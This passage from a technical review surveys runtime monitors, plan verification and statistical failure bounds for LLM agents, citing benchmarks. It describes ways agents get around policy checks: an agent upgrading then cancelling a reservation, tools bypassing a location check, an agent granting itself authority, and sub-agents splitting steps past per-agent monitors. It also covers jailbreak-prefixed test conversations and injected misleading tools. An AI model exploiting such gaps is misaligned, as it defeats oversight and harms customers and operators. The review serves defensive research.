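The way a monitor responds to a violation makes a large difference. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses using the same VeriGuard policies and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed about 62 percent of tasks when nobody attacked it:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
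| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call, explain, and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

A check that explains why an action is forbidden but doesn't block it is unsafe because the agent may repeat the action, while one that only blocks the action leaves the agent to guess what went wrong. Agent-C instead replaces the forbidden action with a permitted one. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised task completion in Agent-C's tests.

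Soteria, from He and colleagues, prepares for recovery from a blocked call in advance. The agent first writes a plan with branches in a restricted language. Dafny, the proof checker that Moon and Varshney also use, checks whether every call meets its tool's preconditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it follows the rules. For example, if a plan cancels a reservation without checking whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, Dafny rejects it and the agent revises it. During the run, the agent may depart from the plan, but the monitor checks every call. If the monitor blocks one, the agent can return to the plan's remaining steps.

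He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows safe success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of them:

| Tasks | No checks | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114) | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Files and other office tools (43) | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria had no violations with any model, largely because the evaluation counted violations of the same 98 rules that the monitor enforced, and the researchers corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The higher success rates are more informative, though some of the gain has little to do with safety. Without a plan, Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed on a retail task and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. Both the plan and the monitor seem to matter, since adding the monitor as the last component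 raised the safe success rate of Gemini 3 Flash on airline tasks from 38 to 62 percent.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec is less certain for weaker models. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0, with overlapping confidence intervals, although Soteria had fewer planning attempts than in the main test. Soteria also more than doubled the cost of airline tasks with Opus 4.6, because it writes a new plan after each customer message. On the file and office tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30 percent without checks and 19 percent with Soteria, but most of the tasks completed without checks broke a rule.

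### Grading the evidence

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims in this field with GRADE, a scheme from medical research whose ratings run from High to Very Low. They started each claim at High and subtracted a level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine ended at Very Low, meaning the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. These ratings are lenient, because GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

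The verifier tax is one of the seven claims rated Very Low, because it comes from a single study in a narrow, simulated setting. Dantas and colleagues also word the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), but the comparison with unmonitored agents does not support that wording. The claim that run-time enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains is also rated Very Low.

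Their systematic search ended in May 2026, before Reddy and colleagues and He and colleagues published. Together, the studies suggest that blocking alone often fails to produce safe completions, but precise checks can help where the tools accept forbidden calls, and letting the system replan can help much more. Most of this evidence comes from two simulated customer-service domains, and nobody has tested these monitors on the strongest models of late 2026.

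### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Even a correct block can leave the customer worse off. Suppose an agent is moving a passenger to a different flight. It cancels the old reservation, which the policy allows, and then tries to pay for the new one with a card that isn't in the customer's profile, which the policy forbids. The monitor blocks the payment, and the passenger now has no flight. Checking one call at a time can't catch this problem before the cancellation, but checking the whole plan can if the rules require a valid payment method before the agent cancels.

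An agent can also defeat the purpose of a rule through a series of permitted steps. The airline in tau²-bench allows cancellation of business-class reservations but restricts it for cheaper ones. An unmonitored agent described by He and colleagues upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave it full credit. Soteria's published rule requires a look-up before the cancellation that shows business class or another valid reason, so an agent could probably satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade. To close this gap, the rule would have to refer to the class at the start of the conversation.

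Dividing the work among sub-agents makes such combinations harder to detect. Suppose one sub-agent handles upgrades and another handles cancellations, each with its own monitor. The second monitor's log includes every call its sub-agent makes, but it shows only an ordinary business-class reservation. Only a monitor with a log of the whole pipeline could connect the cancellation to the upgrade. Dantas and colleagues found no evaluation of AgentSpec with more than one agent.

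A shared log also has to handle simultaneous requests. If the shop allows $100 in refunds per customer and two sub-agents each propose an $80 refund to the same customer at the same time, both calls can pass unless the monitor checks and reserves the amount in one operation. The log can't include calls that an outside agent makes when the orchestrator reaches that agent through A2A.

The monitor also has to cover every tool that can cause the same effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that restricts where agents may place records. An audit found three tools that bypassed the check: one created records, one copied them and one summarised them. An agent that needed authority to release something could also grant itself that authority. The developers added a test that tries to place a record in a forbidden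 location with every tool that can place records, and fails unless the system refuses each attempt. The test is easy to repeat whenever someone adds a tool, but somebody first has to recognise that the new tool can place records.

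## Statistical bounds on failure

When code can't check a property, such as the accuracy of a sub-agent's summary, a developer has to rely on tests. If the tests are properly sampled, the developer can still give a distributional guarantee, which is a statistical bound on the failure rate for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer draws 300 tasks at random from those the financial planner will receive, runs each once and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

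(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1 percent. If the planner failed more often than that, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would show no failures. The 95 percent confidence level describes the method, which sets the bound too low in at most 5 percent of tests. It is not the probability that this particular planner fails less than 1 percent of the time.

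After n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 runs without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a planner that handles 10,000 requests would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once.

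The bound covers only failures that the test detects. If the checker misses half of them, the bound from 300 clean runs rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. The developer also needs new tasks after fixing a failure, because a planner adjusted until it passes 300 particular tasks may still fail on others.

### Why retries don't count as new tasks

If the developer instead draws 10 tasks and runs each 30 times, the total is still 300 runs. But if the planner always fails on one task in ten and never on the rest, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of the 300 runs fails. For predicting failures on new tasks, 300 runs without a failure count as only 10 independent samples, which give an upper bound of 26 percent on the failure rate. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency on a given task, as pass^k does.

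Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, points out that correlated actions within a run are not additional independent trials. Persistent memory can also make whole runs dependent on each other, because a wrong note from the first run may affect the next fifty. Clearing the memory between runs restores independence, but then the test leaves out errors that build up in memory over months.

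Saved progress also changes what a clean record means. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources, that has several steps. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5 percent confidence, this record can't rule out a success rate of about 9 percent per step. The chance that the agent completes the whole task is then at most 1 percent over

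- 169 attempts at single steps, if every failure sends the agent back to the start
- 10 attempts, if it keeps the progress it has made.

An agent that saves its partial results in shared memory is probably closer to the second case.

These figures assume that the tested success rates remain upper limits in deployment, regardless of what happened earlier. An average rate isn't enough to guarantee this, because one success can make another more likely. Suppose each of two steps succeeds in 1 percent of fresh attempts. If the attempts are independent, both succeed 0.01 percent of the time. If both depend on the same hidden flaw, which is present 1 percent of the time, both succeed 1 percent of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test does not check whether the rates remain upper limits.

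### Adding up the parts

A developer can also test the parts separately. Suppose the planner's data, risk and transaction agents each break their specification in at most 1 percent of runs, and the planner works whenever none of them does. The whole then fails in at most 3 percent of runs. This is the union bound:

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

The union bound holds because adding the agents' failure rates counts every run with a failure at least once, and counts runs in which several agents fail more than once. It doesn't require the agents to fail independently. If each of three agents fails in 1 percent of runs, at least one fails in 3 percent of runs when they never fail together, 2.97 percent when they fail independently, and 1 percent when they always fail together.

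The same reasoning applies to the developer's confidence in the three bounds. If each 1 percent bound comes from a test with 95 percent confidence, each has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then up to 15 percent, so the developer can be only 85 percent confident that all three hold. To be 95 percent confident overall, the developer needs about 98.3 percent confidence in each bound, which takes 408 clean runs per agent instead of about 300.

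Testing the whole planner takes fewer runs than testing each agent separately, because 300 runs without a failure bound the planner's failure rate at 1 percent directly. Separate tests are worthwhile when the developer can reuse them, for example in several pipelines or after replacing one agent.

### When one part changes another part's inputs

Reusing a component's test results is safe only if the component still receives the same kind of input. An assume-guarantee contract makes this condition explicit by stating an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee that the output satisfies whenever the assumption holds. A probabilistic contract also states how often the guarantee holds.

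Suppose the risk agent fails on 0.1 percent of simple portfolios and 9.1 percent of complicated ones. If 10 percent of the test cases were complicated, it failed 1 percent of the time in testing. Then the developer replaces the orchestrator's model, and the new model handles more of the simple portfolios itself, so half of those it delegates are complicated. The risk agent now fails 4.6 percent of the time, although nobody has changed it. Every input may still have the right format, so a format check wouldn't reveal the problem.

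### A proposal with three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a chain of such contracts in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest.

| Layer | When it checks | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
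| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | The plan matches the request, visits only authorised rooms and follows policy and ethical rules |
| Operational | Once sensor data are available | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified; here the layer blocks room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | The robot avoids collisions, limits its force and stops safely if something goes wrong |

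Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The user layer guarantees an authorised plan, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees certified conditions and a speed limit, which the functional layer assumes. Reports of problems go in the opposite direction. If furniture blocks the way in room 18, the functional layer reports it and the system can make a new plan.

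Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary because each needs information that becomes available at a different time. Their argument is convincing for a robot, but a pipeline that only calls software tools has no obvious counterpart to controlling force and speed.

They illustrate the calculation with assumed success rates of 95, 90 and 92 percent. The failure rates add up to 23 percent, so by the union bound the system is safe in at least 77 percent of runs. A second formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

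P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational | user) × P(functional | user and operational)

Each later factor is a layer's success rate on only the runs in which the earlier layers succeeded. These factors can be higher than the layers' overall success rates if the user layer filters out plans that would cause trouble later. With assumed values of 94 and 96 percent for the later factors, the product of all the factors is 85.7 percent.

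Another of their formulas is wrong as stated. It adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together to the union bound's 77 percent, and they present the result as a guaranteed minimum. The result is actually a maximum, because the formula leaves out the correction for runs in which all three layers fail. In their own example it gives 83.0 percent, while the exact calculation from the same rates gives 82.6, so a developer who relied on the formula would slightly overstate the system's safety.

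Bensalem and colleagues leave several problems open:

- Each step in a run depends on earlier steps, and layers that share a language model may fail together. Standard methods for independent data don't apply, and the alternatives each solve only part of the problem.
- The uncertainty in the estimates grows with each layer, so the final bound may be too loose to be useful.
- Conditions drift after deployment. The group would like guarantees that weaken gradually as this happens, but for language models nobody has a good measure of how far conditions have moved.
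- The framework covers a single agent. The user layer checks a plan against one person's request and certifies nothing about messages from other agents.

A developer can avoid part of the first problem by recording one result per layer for each run, if the runs are independent. The last problem is the most serious for a pipeline that delegates. The group suggests another layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person, but has not built it.

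### Bounding one model's outputs

Three methods from 2025 give bounds for a single model. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt follows a rule. The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the model supplies each token's probability. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response. A program checks each completed response against the rule.

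Suppose the completed responses that follow the rule have a total probability of 70 percent, those that break it have 12 percent, and the remaining 18 percent is unresolved. The probability that a response follows the rule is then between 70 and 88 percent. This range has no sampling error, and it narrows as the search continues.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on private email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts for each. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10 percent chance of producing a response with the prohibited content. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 34 for a method based on sampling. The sampling method also had to reach certainty by adding up the probabilities of the responses it drew. An ordinary statistical test, which accepts a small chance of error, would probably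 have classified many more prompts than the sampling method did.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM, a method for bounding the risk that a model gives dangerous help at some point in a conversation. For each harmful goal, three language models wrote a set of related questions, and the researchers defined several methods for drawing random sequences from it. In one method, the next question depends on whether the model refused the previous one. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each combination of goal and method, and GPT-4o judged the answers. On cybercrime, with some questions preceded by a prompt designed to bypass safety training, the median 95 percent interval for the risk was 72 to 94 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 to 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7 percent even if the model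 gives no dangerous help in any of them.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts and drawing independent samples from it. One test measured how accurately the model Qwen2-VL-7B identified whether a right turn was possible in simulated driving scenes, all of which allowed one. With 200 samples per condition, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather and 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain, so a bound from the clear-weather test does not hold in heavy rain.

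### What a pipeline would need

BEAVER checks rules that depend only on the text of the response. The text "refund order 17" doesn't show whether the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, which determines whether the refund is permitted. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, which developers who use a model through an API usually can't get in full. The responses in its tests had at most 32 tokens, but a sub-agent may write thousands, and the computation required grows with length.

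A bound for prompts that a researcher wrote may not apply to a pipeline, where the orchestrator writes the sub-agents' prompts. Multiplying separate bounds for each step doesn't help much either. In conversations, this product shrinks exponentially with the number of turns, so *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on it.

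Lumos treats the system as a black box, so in principle a developer could use it to sample tasks for a whole pipeline. The developer would still have to build a test environment with realistic tools and memory, and write a check for unsafe actions and stale values. This would give the same kind of bound as the 300-run test.

The closest existing work to a pipeline is *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025). It tests a program that shortlists ten tools from a large collection, together with a model that picks one. Each run has ten rounds, and one bad choice fails the whole run, so each run is one independent sample even though its rounds influence each other.

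### Changes that void a bound

Yeon and colleagues also tested the effect of letting other people add tools to the collection. In each round, a language model wrote five misleading tools, taking the previous choice into account. Some had labels such as "official", and others were near-copies of existing tools. With either kind, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of successful runs was about 20 percent, far below the accuracy with the original tools. This is partly due to the strict scoring, since a model that chose correctly 85 percent of the time in each of ten independent rounds would complete only 20 percent of runs. The tests used small models, and stronger ones may do better. But a bound for the original collection doesn't apply once anyone can add tools to it.

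Replacing a model invalidates the bound for every part that uses it. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts can stay the same, but the developer must re-estimate their probabilities from new runs. Later parts also need new tests if the new model changes what they receive. Changing the sampling settings can also affect the bound. When Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether Qwen3 4B kept email addresses private, one response per prompt at the default settings gave an interval of 94 to 99 percent. BEAVER, which used the model's unmodified probabilities, gave average lower and upper bounds of 52 and 76 percent for the same prompts.

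A developer can deal with known changes by keeping the versions of models and tools fixed and retesting after each update. Adversaries are harder to handle because they don't choose inputs at random. Singh proves that no finite test before approval can limit the harm from an adversary who behaves normally until approval and only then attacks. Monitoring after approval can reveal such an attack. A guarantee that covers every model output, such as one enforced by checking the account number before each payment, doesn't depend on how the attacker behaved during the test.
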